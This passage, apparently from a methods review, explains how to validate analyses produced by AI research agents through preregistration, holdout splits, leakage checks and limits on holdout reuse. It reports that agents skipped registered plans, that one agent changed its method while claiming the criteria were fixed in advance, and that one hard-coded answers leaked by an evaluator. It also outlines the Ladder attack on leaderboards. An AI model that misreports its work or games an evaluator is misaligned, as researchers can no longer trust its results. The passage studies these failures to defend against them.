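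Outside physics, Nosek and colleagues suggest scrambling some of the observations, so that an analyst can deal with outliers and check assumptions without learning the outcome. This would suit agents well. A researcher could give the agent a file with shuffled treatment labels, store the real labels where the agent cannot reach them, and run the finished script on the real file once. The method works for a question chosen in advance, but it cannot help an agent discover which treatment has an effect, because shuffling destroys that information.

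Blinding is also weaker when the analyst already knows something about the data. Nosek and colleagues describe a political scientist who plans to study religiosity and volunteering in a survey. She has never looked at those variables, but she has seen that political ideology and charitable giving are related there. Religiosity probably correlates with ideology, and volunteering with giving, so she can guess part of the answer. A language model may know far more about a famous public dataset, because its training text may include the published results, so hiding the file does not make its plan blind. Mertens and Krypotos (2019), in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, still consider registration worthwhile for existing data and offer a template for it. Nosek and colleagues advise stating what the analyst already knew.

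### Vague plans and plans that agents ignore

A vague plan leaves researchers free to choose which result counts as a success. Nosek and colleagues note that if a researcher predicts only that a treatment will improve health, an improvement in any one of five outcomes can count. Specific plans help only if researchers report everything in them. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists complete reporting among the key features of preregistration, but human researchers often leave things out. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of preregistered studies in which 40% of the papers omitted at least one experimental condition and 70% omitted at least one outcome.

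Agents make specific plans easier because their analysis is a program, so a researcher can register the script itself, which leaves much less to interpretation than a description in words. The danger is greater when the plan is a text, because the agent may not follow it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent on four language models, most of them with a written plan for fixing software bugs. Compliance varied between the models, and GPT-5 mini, for example, usually skipped reproducing the bug. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations. These were software tasks, and stronger models have appeared since, but Moreno and colleagues also found that agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ignored instructions buried in a long context.

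An agent's statement that it followed the plan is weak evidence that it did. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, describes an agent whose results exceeded a variance limit it had set earlier. The agent changed how it pooled the data but still described all its criteria as stated in advance. Luna, by contrast, followed its simple rules for choosing from a fixed menu, so short plans with few options may be more reliable. It is safer still to have a program outside the agent's control run the registered script and stop if any frozen file has changed.

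Even perfectly followed plans can mislead if there are many of them. Nosek and colleagues imagine a laboratory that registers every experiment and gets one positive result in twenty, which is what chance alone would produce. An agent could register thousands of plans in a day. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI scientists register their hypotheses in a machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test. Readers could then count the failures along with the successes, if the repository shows every entry.

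### Exploration and confirmation

Neufeld and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who warned in 1969 against concentrating on confirmation at the expense of exploration. "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" he asked. His warning is especially relevant to agents, whose main advantage is that they can try many ideas nobody would have written into a plan.

Preregistration still allows exploration. Nosek and colleagues want researchers to label it, and they argue that a purely exploratory paper should contain no p-values because it tests no hypothesis. Vaccaro adds that a surprising result is more credible if researchers label it exploratory and then confirm it in a registered follow-up. The two stages are easy to combine when the analyst is an agent. The agent explores one part of the data freely while the researcher seals the rest, and the researcher then registers the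 winning script and runs it on the sealed part.

Testing on only half the data reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. A test that would detect an effect in 80% of samples using the full dataset detects it in about 51% using half. Nosek and colleagues see no way to avoid this loss when data are scarce, and they accept that progress in such fields will be slower.

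## When is one test on held-out data enough?

In data splitting, part of a dataset stays sealed while someone explores the rest. Neufeld and colleagues trace the idea back to at least a 1975 paper by the statistician David Cox. If certain conditions hold, one ordinary test on the sealed part is then enough, with no correction for the search.

### Why the search does not affect the test

The researcher randomly splits the data into a search sample and a holdout. The agent works only with the search sample, where it can plot, fit and discard as much as it likes before submitting one model. Nothing in the holdout influenced that model, so testing it there is like testing a model that someone wrote down in advance. If we kept the same search sample and drew many new holdouts, the model would stay the same, and an ordinary 95% interval would contain its true accuracy for 95% of the holdouts. This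 is true for every possible search sample, so it is also true on average over all of them.

Kuchibhotla and colleagues put the argument in one line. Let q̂ be the model that the search selects, θ_q the true value of some quantity for a model q, and θ̂_q the estimate of it from the holdout. If the observations are independent, then for any set A of possible errors

P(θ̂_q̂ − θ_q̂ ∈ A | q̂ = q) = P(θ̂_q − θ_q ∈ A).

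The left side is the chance of such an error when the search selected q, and the right side is the chance when a researcher fixed q beforehand. They are equal, so the usual formulas apply. The result is conditionally valid, meaning that the error rate holds among just the datasets on which the search selected this model.

The argument assumes nothing about how the search worked, so a holdout test doesn't require a log of the search. A Bonferroni correction would require a list of everything the agent might have tried if given a different sample.

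Suppose the winner classifies 84% of 2,000 held-out cases correctly. The standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 2,000), or 0.82 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 82.4% to 85.6%. The calculation is the same whether the agent tried one candidate or a million. The best of the 1,000 coin-flip classifiers, which scored about 55% on the search sample, would score about 50% on new cases.

### How much data to hold out

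Holding out more cases makes the accuracy estimate more precise but leaves the agent fewer cases to learn from. At 84% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.2 points with 500 held-out cases, and narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 5,200.

Testing on only part of the data reduces power. A test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true effect is 2.80 standard errors. If the test uses half the data, the standard error grows by a factor of √2, and the same effect is only 1.98 standard errors. The threshold for significance is 1.96, so the test detects the effect only about half the time.

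| Share of the data used for the test | Width of the interval | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (model fixed in advance) | 1.00 | 80% |
| 80% | 1.12 | 71% |
| 50% | 1.41 | 51% |
| 20% | 2.24 | 24% |

Cox calculated how the share of data used for searching affects the chance of success in a simple case, where only one of several groups of measurements has a mean above zero. The procedure uses part of the data to pick the group with the highest average and the rest to test that group. Vovk (2020) reprints Cox's results in *A note on data splitting with e-values*. With ten groups, a true effect of four standard errors and a test at the 1% level, the procedure picks the right group and finds a significant result in 54% of samples if it uses 20% of the data for picking, 64% if it uses 40%, and 53% if it uses 60%. A test that uses all the data and corrects for the ten groups succeeds in 82% of samples.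 With only two groups, 20% is the best of these three shares for picking.

A search over more candidates needs a larger share of the data, but no general formula gives the right share, and Kuchibhotla and colleagues say there is no clear guidance on split sizes. A reasonable approach is to decide the smallest effect that would matter, hold out enough data to detect it, and give the agent the rest.

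The agent may also choose a worse model when it has less data. Gunsilius and colleagues mention splitting the data as a possible solution but prefer to let the agent see all of it, because splitting restricts the agent's flexibility.

### Patients, hospitals and time periods

The proof requires the holdout to be independent of the search sample. Suppose a medical dataset has ten scans from each patient. If a random split puts scans from the same patient in both samples, a model can score well by recognising patients instead of the disease. The researcher should put all of a patient's scans in the same sample.

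The standard error must also account for any grouping among the cases. Suppose the 2,000 held-out cases are ten scans from each of 200 patients, and the model's errors on two scans from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 5.5 times as large as for independent cases, and the interval around 84% runs from 80.2% to 87.8%.

The right unit to hold out also depends on the claim. If people will use the model at new hospitals, the researcher should hold out whole hospitals. Three held-out hospitals then give only three observations of how well the model transfers, even if they treat 50,000 patients. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents to improve models that predict how drug-like molecules behave. In two of its three benchmarks, it split the molecules by scaffold, the core structure that a family of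 molecules shares, so that the test contained families absent from the training data.

For data collected over time, the researcher usually holds out the latest block, because a random split would let the model learn from the months just before and after the one it has to predict. The first held-out months may still depend on the last months of the search sample, and leaving a gap between the two reduces this dependence. Kuchibhotla and colleagues warn that the simple proof fails for dependent data, and that extensions to weakly dependent data are not yet mature enough for wide use.

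Some data cannot be split. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a study with one measurement per candidate. If the search picks a winner from some of the measurements, the others contain no information about that winner.

### Several finalists and a baseline

A researcher may want to test more than one candidate. *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (2008), a paper on choosing among many variables, describes the usual rule, which uses one half of the data to cut a long list of variables to a short one and the other half to test those that remain. The paper multiplies each p-value only by the number of variables on the short list.

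Correcting for five finalists widens the interval for a model with 84% accuracy on 2,000 cases from 1.6 to 2.1 points on either side. The correction also reduces the power of a test from 80% at the 5% level to 59% at the corrected level.

If the researcher instead reports the best of the five with an ordinary interval, the winner's curse returns on a smaller scale. If five unrelated models were all 84% accurate, the best test score would be about 85%. It is simpler to choose one finalist by its score on the search sample and test only that one. Ning and colleagues did this after their agents had tried three kinds of change to a model. For each task, they chose the kind with the best validation score and looked only at its test score.

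The researcher should score the baseline on the same held-out cases and analyse the differences case by case. Because the two models usually succeed and fail on the same cases, this analysis can detect a difference even when their separate intervals overlap. Suppose the winner scores 84% and the baseline 82% on 2,000 cases. Their separate 95% intervals overlap (82.4% to 85.6% and 80.3% to 83.7%). But if only the winner is right on 100 cases and only the baseline is right on 60, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. The whole interval is above zero, which is good evidence that the winner is better.

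### Random splits give unstable answers

Cox himself objected that two people who analyse the same data by the same method can get different answers if they split the data differently. In *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014), 50 random splits of one riboflavin dataset gave "wildly different p-values" for the same variable.

Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, found the same instability in published economics. One study of 390 candidates for parliament in Sierra Leone used cross-validation, which scores each model on several held-out parts of the data in turn, to choose which of 48 characteristics to include. Across random divisions of the data, the two most common results were a model with 14 characteristics and one with none.

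A test on a single random split is still valid, because its error rate already averages over the possible splits. But an agent could redraw the split until the test is significant, so the plan should fix the random seed.

Averaging over many splits reduces the instability. *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* repeats the whole procedure, including the selection, on many random splits, and one version then doubles the median p-value. The doubling covers the worst case. If the null hypothesis is true, each p-value is below 0.025 in at most 2.5% of samples. The doubled median is below 0.05 only when at least half of the p-values are below 0.025, which can happen in at most 5% of samples. The bound is usually far too cautious. In *Finite Sample Hypothesis Tests for Stacked Estimating Equations* (2019), a multi-split test of this family rejected a true null hypothesis only 12 times in 100,000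 simulations.

Vovk proposes using e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so a researcher can average over 100 splits without doubling the result. Two researchers who do this will get nearly the same answer.

Cross-fitting uses every case for both training and testing. The researcher trains one model on the first half of the data and tests it on the second, trains another on the second half and tests it on the first, and averages the two results. With ten parts instead of two, each model trains on 90% of the data. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) proves that ordinary confidence intervals are valid for many such averages, and recommends using few parts and repeating the procedure as many times as the computing budget allows.

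Fava also shows that ordinary intervals can be too narrow when two models perform almost equally well, which is common when an agent makes small improvements to a baseline. He proposes first testing whether any of the trained models beats the baseline. If the test finds no improvement, he extends the interval to include zero.

The averaged result describes a set of models, not a single one. A fresh agent that has not seen the other parts would have to search each part of the data, and these searches might produce quite different programs. The result would measure how well this kind of search performs on average. Letting an agent search the full dataset and then cross-validating only the winning script is not valid, because every case has already influenced that script.

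### A forecasting search tested on later data

A split by date involves no random draw. Shin used one to test the three searches for better ways to combine forecasts of euro-area growth. The task came from a 2019 study by Diebold and Shin, which had found a promising method but no practical way to set its two tuning parameters. The agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, worked with an instruction file, a script, an evaluator and a log. The instructions, about 835 words long, set a budget of roughly 200 experiments. The script combined the predictions of 23 forecasters into one forecast, and the evaluator ran it for 65 quarters up to the end of 2016, giving it only earlier data each time.

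Each run started from the simple average of the forecasts. In the 661 experiments, the agent kept 149 changes and discarded 504, and the other 8 crashed. Shin downloaded the forecasts and growth figures for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches ended, so the agent could not have found them in its folder.

The table gives each method's error divided by the error of the simple average, so a value below 1 is an improvement. The p-values come from one-sided tests of whether the method beats the simple average on the later quarters.

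| Method | Experiments | Search sample | 36 later quarters | p-value | Later quarters without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average of up to six forecasters (2019 study) | – | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.24 | 0.932 |
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.18 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.13 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 0.85 | 1.165 |

The holdout served its main purpose of exposing inflated scores. Run 3's lead disappeared and Run 2's shrank by more than half, although Runs 1 and 2 still beat the older methods.

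But 36 quarters are too few to show that Run 1 or Run 2 is really better. Shin warns that the tests have low power and treats the p-values as descriptive. Year-over-year growth figures overlap from one quarter to the next, so forecast errors come in streaks and the data contain less information than 36 independent cases would. The pandemic makes this worse, since the four quarters of 2020 account for about 87% of the simple average's squared error. A rough calculation suggests that if Run 2 kept the same lead, it would take about 75 quarters, or 19 years, for the result to become significant.

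Run 3's failure is uncertain too. When Shin rebuilt the dataset from newer sources, with revised growth figures, Run 3 went from 9% worse than the simple average to 4% better, and neither difference was significant. Runs 1 and 2 barely changed.

Shin also scored two earlier versions of each winning method on the later quarters. Without its last step, which corrects for the most recent error, Run 2's method beat the simple average by only 1%. This comparison helps explain where the gain came from, but it is exploratory because Shin did not plan a test for each of the nine methods.

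A drop in performance on new data is not enough to identify its cause. Ning and colleagues tested their agents' model changes on 22 tasks about how the body handles drugs. The best of 100 changes beat the baseline by 4.1% on the validation data but by 0.3% on the test data. They attribute the difference to chance in a small validation sample. On another benchmark, extra training data that the agents had found raised the validation score by 2.2% but lowered the test score by 1.9%, probably because the extra data came from different laboratory tests.

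### Conditions and limits

One test on held-out data is enough if:

1. The holdout is independent of the search sample, in units that match the claim.
2. No information about the holdout reached the agent, including through the language model's training data.
3. The researcher fixed the model, the baseline, the measure and the test before scoring.
4. The researcher scores the holdout once, with a correction if there are several finalists.
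5. The holdout is large enough to detect the smallest difference that matters.

Even then, the result applies only to the population the holdout came from. A model that is 84% accurate on held-out patients from one hospital may do much worse at another, and the interval from 82.4% to 85.6% does not account for that risk.

A holdout test also cannot show by itself that an association is causal. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, its association with deaths will appear in the holdout too, with a valid confidence interval. If the data come from a randomised trial, a holdout test can support a causal claim because of the randomisation, not the split.

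Finally, testing one winner gives little evidence about the search method that produced it. Two of Shin's three winners held up, but with only three runs, a 95% interval for the method's success rate would be 9% to 99%, and it would apply only to this one forecasting problem. Ning and colleagues offer better evidence because they tested agents on 36 tasks. The changes that looked best on validation data improved the test score on 21 of them.

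## How does information about the holdout leak into the search?

Leakage occurs when information about the holdout reaches the model or the search before the final test. Even if the agent never opens the holdout file, information can get through a researcher's data cleaning, the language model's training text, or an error message. The resulting score is too high but looks like it came from a valid test.

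Leakage was common in published science before agents wrote any of the code. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews from 17 fields that found leakage in 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The list cannot show how common leakage is overall, because it includes only reviews that found errors. In those reviews, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in a neuroimaging review to all 17 in a satellite imaging review.

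Kapoor and Narayanan also checked the code of four prominent studies reporting that machine learning predicts civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older method. All four had leakage that nobody could have found by reading the papers, and correcting the errors eliminated the advantage.

### Duplicated and related rows

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80%, but 10% of the held-out rows also appear in the training data and the model has memorised them. It gets all of those right and 80% of the others, so its score is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 80% = 82%. On 2,000 held-out cases, the 95% interval runs from 80.3% to 83.7%, which excludes the true value. A larger holdout with the same overlap would narrow the interval but leave it centred on 82%.

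Duplicates do more damage if the training data also share rows with the validation data that guide the search. A candidate that memorises rows and has a true accuracy of 80% would then score 82% on the validation data, so the search would choose it over a better candidate that memorises nothing and has a true accuracy of 81%.

Copying holdout rows into the training data raises the score more for models that can easily fit single rows. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, copied 20% of the test rows into the training data of eight datasets. This raised AUC by 2.55 points for random forests, which can isolate individual rows, and by 0.65 points for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 50%. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested six kinds of model and found that unrestricted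 decision trees gained most from duplicates.

Related rows leak information in the same way. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) criticises a study that had the same people in its training and test data, so a model could learn how those individuals move. According to *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), the typical signs of such leakage are very high accuracy, almost no confusion between classes, and training and test curves that move closely together.

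To test for duplicates, a researcher can search for identical or nearly identical rows across the split and score the model on them separately. In the example above, the model would score 100% on the duplicates and 80% on the rest. To test for related rows, the researcher can split the data again by person, patient or site and see how far the score falls.

### Preprocessing on the whole dataset

Before modelling, researchers usually fill in missing values, rescale columns and drop variables that look useless. If they do this on the whole file before setting aside the holdout, the training data contain information about the holdout rows. In one of the civil-war studies, the researchers filled in missing values for the training and test data together.

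The damage is greatest when preprocessing uses the outcome. Target encoding, for example, replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome of the people in it. If a postcode has two people and one is in the holdout, that person's outcome makes up half of the average. Sharma tested this with categories assigned at random, which cannot predict the outcome. For logistic regression, the leak raised AUC by 5.9 points with about two rows per category and by 0.6 points with fifty.

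The table shows average changes in AUC, in points. The figure for variable selection describes a hard case, because Sharma added at least 150 columns of pure noise to each dataset for that test.

| Leak | Sharma (8 datasets) | Roth (up to 2,047 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling on all rows | −0.01 | 0.0 |
| Filling missing values from all rows | −0.11 | – |
| Choosing variables with all outcomes | +1.93 | about 0, or +1.8 with many variables per row |
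| Target encoding on all rows | +2.42 | +2.1 |

Rescaling the data and filling in missing values did almost no harm here, but Sharma warns that other preprocessing that ignores the outcome can still bias a test.

Agents have picked up these habits from public code. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that agent-written programs often join the training and test data before processing them. This is common in code from Kaggle, a site for prediction competitions, where the aim is to do well on one fixed test set. *ML2B* (2025) found possible leakage in about 4% of 2,520 agent submissions. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) checks notebooks for such errors automatically, and the agent in *MLE-STAR* (2025) has a language model check every script before running it. But a tool that reads the agent's code cannot find a leak that happened before the agent received the data.

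Shuffling the outcomes can reveal a leak. The researcher shuffles them across the whole original file, then runs everything from the first cleaning step to the holdout score. Without a leak, no model can reliably predict shuffled outcomes, so an AUC that stays above 50% over many shuffles means that held-out outcomes are leaking into the search.

### Time order

A random split lets the model learn from cases later than the ones it has to predict, which matters only if conditions change. Roth compared random splits with splits by date and found that random splits overstated AUC by 2.3 points on average in 14 datasets with genuine timestamps and real drift. In 92 exchange-rate datasets used as a control, the difference was close to zero. Rerunning the evaluation with a split by date therefore both detects this leak and corrects it.

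Splitting the data by date does not prevent leakage when a column contains information from after the event being predicted. For example, a hospital record may include a discharge code that staff enter only when a patient has died. A model that uses this code to predict deaths will do well on the holdout but fail on current patients, whose records don't have the code yet. Typically, one such variable accounts for most of the model's accuracy. The way to check for this problem is to find out when each column's value became available.

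Agents with web access can also break the time order, because a page may keep its old date after someone updates it. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) searched Google and DuckDuckGo with date filters that should return only pages from before a cutoff. About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) therefore adds three safeguards to the date filter: a language model that screens the results, date limits on the agent's other tools, and a block on the sites that publish the outcomes.

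Filtering removes some leaks but not all. Reviewers for *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, confirmed leaks in 137 (1.37%) of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. If leaks were spread randomly across results, an agent that read 50 results per question would see at least one leak on about half of its questions.

### What the language model read in training

An agent without web access may still know the outcomes, because its language model was trained on text that described them. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) developed a test for this in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares rose by as much as 318% after news of a government loan, the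 model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up".

Across many companies, the model named a direction for dates up to December 2023, when its training data end, and almost never for later ones. When Gao and colleagues used it to predict returns from news headlines, its predictions were more accurate for dates it seemed to have memorized. This difference disappeared for 2024. Hiding company names removes some of the cues, but they warn that subtler ones remain.

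A search on a public dataset faces the same risk. Shin kept the later growth figures away from the agent but warns that the language model's training data may cover those years. Text from 2020 describes growth collapsing and then rebounding, and training on it could lead an agent to favour methods that adjust quickly to recent errors.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some settled before the models' training data ended and some after. The models did much better on the earlier ones, and an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so reading it would rarely have revealed the leak.

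But part of that gap may have another cause. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions settled after their training data ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older of these questions, a pattern auditors usually read as memorisation. A model's legitimate background knowledge goes stale after its cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage.

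Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to separate background knowledge from memorised answers. Background knowledge fades gradually, while memorised answers stop at the training cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there indicates leakage. A researcher can also compare the model with another whose training ended before any of the questions were settled. Using these methods, they found no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged, although the tests could miss small leaks.

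Even partial memory of an outcome has a large effect on a forecast's score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome gives a 40% probability to an event that happened, for a score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a quarter of its original value.

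Benchmark questions can also leak into a language model's training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a small model on the questions of six benchmarks, and it scored 10.8 points higher on average than a version trained on clean data. According to *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), further training on other text can hide such an advantage, and later fine-tuning can bring it back. A small score gap at one stage of training is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on the benchmark.

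The surest way to keep the holdout out of a model's training data is to use data recorded after the training cutoff. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) therefore bases its main analysis on 29 problems from 2025 competitions, about 20% of its dataset. This leaves a small sample, which shrinks further with each new model that has a later cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026) instead trains language models from scratch on text up to a chosen date. Versions also trained on later text did better in simulated trading, with a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.65 instead of 3.20. Such models are expensive to train and much smaller than the ones used in today's agents.

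### Evaluators that reveal the answers

An evaluator has to give the agent some feedback on each candidate. Even if that feedback is a single legitimate score, it reveals a little about the holdout data over hundreds of evaluations. A detailed report can reveal far more.

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, saw this in a search for a program that checks Quran recitation. The program takes a speech-recognition transcript and identifies which verses the person recited and where each one starts. A score of 0 is perfect, and a program that does nothing scores 2. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each ran the search three times on 258 recordings, with no holdout.

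Codex's average error was 0.007 and Claude Code's was 0.078. All six programs used much the same algorithm, but Codex's also contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, some of them tied to individual recordings, while Claude Code's contained none. The evaluator's report printed the correct verses whenever a program made a mistake, and the instructions did not forbid using them.

In a second study, the researchers kept 107 recordings as a holdout, removed the correct answers from the report, told both agents about the holdout and isolated the runs from one another. The table gives average errors over three runs.

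| Agent | First study, search sample | Second study, search sample | Second study, holdout | Holdout, leaving out rejection errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.078 | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Codex | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.251 | 0.085 |

Codex's programs no longer contained verse numbers, and Codex lost its tenfold lead. Its average on the holdout is poor because one run failed to reject one of the only two non-recitation recordings, which added 0.5 to that run's error. Without that part of the score, Codex did better than Claude Code. Its general algorithm was good, but its score on the search sample was about four times too optimistic. Because the researchers made four changes at once, the comparison cannot show which one ended the memorising.

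A Codex run had read the work of other runs through a shared version-control history, and Claude Code had saved notes for future runs in its long-term memory. The researchers therefore discarded the affected runs of the second study and isolated each new run in a fresh copy of the project with no history and no test data.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) tests whether an agent's success depends on information it should not have by giving the agent either a correct value or a matched incorrect one and comparing the results. If only the correct value raises the score, the agent is using it. A researcher could similarly place a few false labels in the evaluator's data. A program that reproduces them must have had access to the labels.

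### Overfitting or noise in AIRA2

AIRA2, a research agent from Meta, closes most of these routes by design (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). It divides the labelled data into three fixed parts. The agents train models on 80% of the data. A separate program scores each candidate on another 10%, whose labels the agents never see, and returns only the score. The last 10% is kept out of the search and used only to choose the final program. The competition's test set then measures the result.

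Hambardzumyan and colleagues used this design to examine an earlier finding about agents in Kaggle competitions. Toledo and colleagues had reported that choosing an agent's final program by its test score instead of its validation score would raise the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. They and others also saw results get worse when searches ran longer. The usual explanation was that agents overfit the validation data.

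Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this by running AIRA2 on 30 competitions with and without the protocol. Without it, the agents chose their own data splits and reported their own scores. The table shows the average percentile on the competition leaderboard.

| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the protocol | 56.8 | 56.3 |

This comparison shows that the protocol as a whole helps, but not why. In a second comparison, the researchers chose the final program by its score on the 10% that had guided the search. If the search had overfitted those cases, this choice should have done clearly worse than one based on the untouched 10%, and the test results should have declined over time. The difference was marginal and the results kept improving, which is evidence against overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that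 the earlier decline came mostly from noisy evaluation, such as lucky data splits and bugs that inflated scores.

That explanation does not remove the selection problem. Choosing the candidate with the luckiest split is the winner's curse, and a fixed split reduces it because every candidate is scored on the same cases. Part of the 9 to 13 point gap is also not real, since choosing by test score favours programs that were lucky on the test set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that real overfitting could still appear with longer searches.

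Hiding the labels also fails if they are available elsewhere. AIRA2 beat the published record on 11 of 20 other research tasks, but a manual audit found problems with five of those 11 results. The problems ranged from using published test answers to using models whose training data probably included the benchmark. The six clean results were mostly on tasks where the agent had to train its models from scratch. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that the language model's training data may have included winning Kaggle solutions, so their main results may also partly reflect memorization.

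### Changes after the holdout result

A researcher can also carry information from the holdout back to the search. Suppose the winner scores 79% on the holdout, and the researcher adds a line to the prompt about missing values, runs the search again and reports a new winner that scores 81% on the same holdout. The agent never saw the holdout, and the log of the second run shows no leak. But the researcher ran the second search only because the first score was disappointing, so the holdout influenced the choice of model and is now part of the search sample.

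This leak leaves no trace in the data or the code. The signs are a second holdout score or a prompt dated after the first score. To make these signs visible, someone other than the researcher can keep the holdout and log every request to score a model. If the researcher changes the prompt after seeing a score, a valid test needs new data.

Askarbekuly and colleagues disclose that they chose the Quran program for their app by comparing the finished programs on the holdout, where it had an error of 0.079, against 0.760 for the hand-built program it replaced. They do not present the 0.079 as an independent final evaluation. The gap is far too large to be explained by choosing the program on the holdout, but the 0.079 is probably slightly too low.

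Holdout results can also leak into the search through the agent's design. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on 18 research tasks. The agents saw only validation scores, and the benchmark tested each run's best program once on held-out data after the search ended. The researchers then studied which agents had done well on which tasks and used what they learned to design a seventh agent, which outperformed the other six. Although each run had only one holdout test, the earlier test results had helped shape the new agent. Zou and colleagues call the result preliminary, and a fair test would need tasks that were not used to design the agent.

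## How many times can the same holdout be used?

Many researchers cannot collect a new holdout for every model they want to score. A hospital may have only 10,000 labelled scans, while an agent can propose 100 models in a night. Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years. The damage from reuse depends partly on how many models are scored on the holdout, but much more on how much information the search gets from each score.

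### Models fixed in advance

Reuse does little harm if the models do not depend on the holdout. Suppose a researcher writes down K models before anyone scores them, then scores all of them on the same n cases. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the score is more than ε away from the true accuracy:

P(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

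The chance that at least one of the K scores is that far off is at most K times as large, by the same adding-up of error chances as in the Bonferroni correction. Setting 2K·e^(−2nε²) equal to a chosen error rate δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n)

With K = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.023. In at least 95% of samples, all 1,000 scores, including the winner's, are therefore within 2.3 percentage points of the true accuracies. The margin is 1.4 points for one model and 3.0 points for a million, because it depends on K only through its logarithm.

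The formula does not apply to an agent that reads each model's score before writing the next, because the agent's list of models is not fixed in advance.

### A majority vote of lucky guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how badly the formula can fail for an adaptive search. Their attacker has no training data and knows only that each answer is yes or no. The attack has three steps:

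1. Submit k lists of random answers and record the score of each.
2. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
3. For each case, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

With 10,000 held-out cases, a random list that survives step 2 is right on about 50.4% of them. If k is 1,000, about 500 such lists survive, and their majority vote is right on about 57% of the held-out cases but only 50% of new ones.

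| Random lists scored | Expected score of the best list | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% |

Blum and Hardt prove that the excess is of order √(k/n), so ten times as many queries roughly triple it. The formula for fixed models would allow an error of only 2.3 points after 1,000 queries, but it does not apply because the majority vote was not among the 1,000 submitted lists. Those lists can be kept or discarded in 2^1,000 ways, each leading to a different final answer.

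Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a competition with 12,000 hidden labels, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. The final submission scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. The attack still works when the organiser rounds scores to about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle limits how often a team can submit and uses separate labels for the final ranking.

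An agent can carry out the same attack without intending to, by building hundreds of small models, keeping those with above-average holdout scores and combining them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists choosing variables and building the components of a combined model among the ordinary ways analysts reuse a holdout adaptively.

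### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the holdout and reveals as little as possible. The researcher sets a threshold, such as one point, a level of random noise, and a budget B. For each model that the analyst submits, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
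2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, to which it adds some noise, it returns the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added, and reduces B by one.
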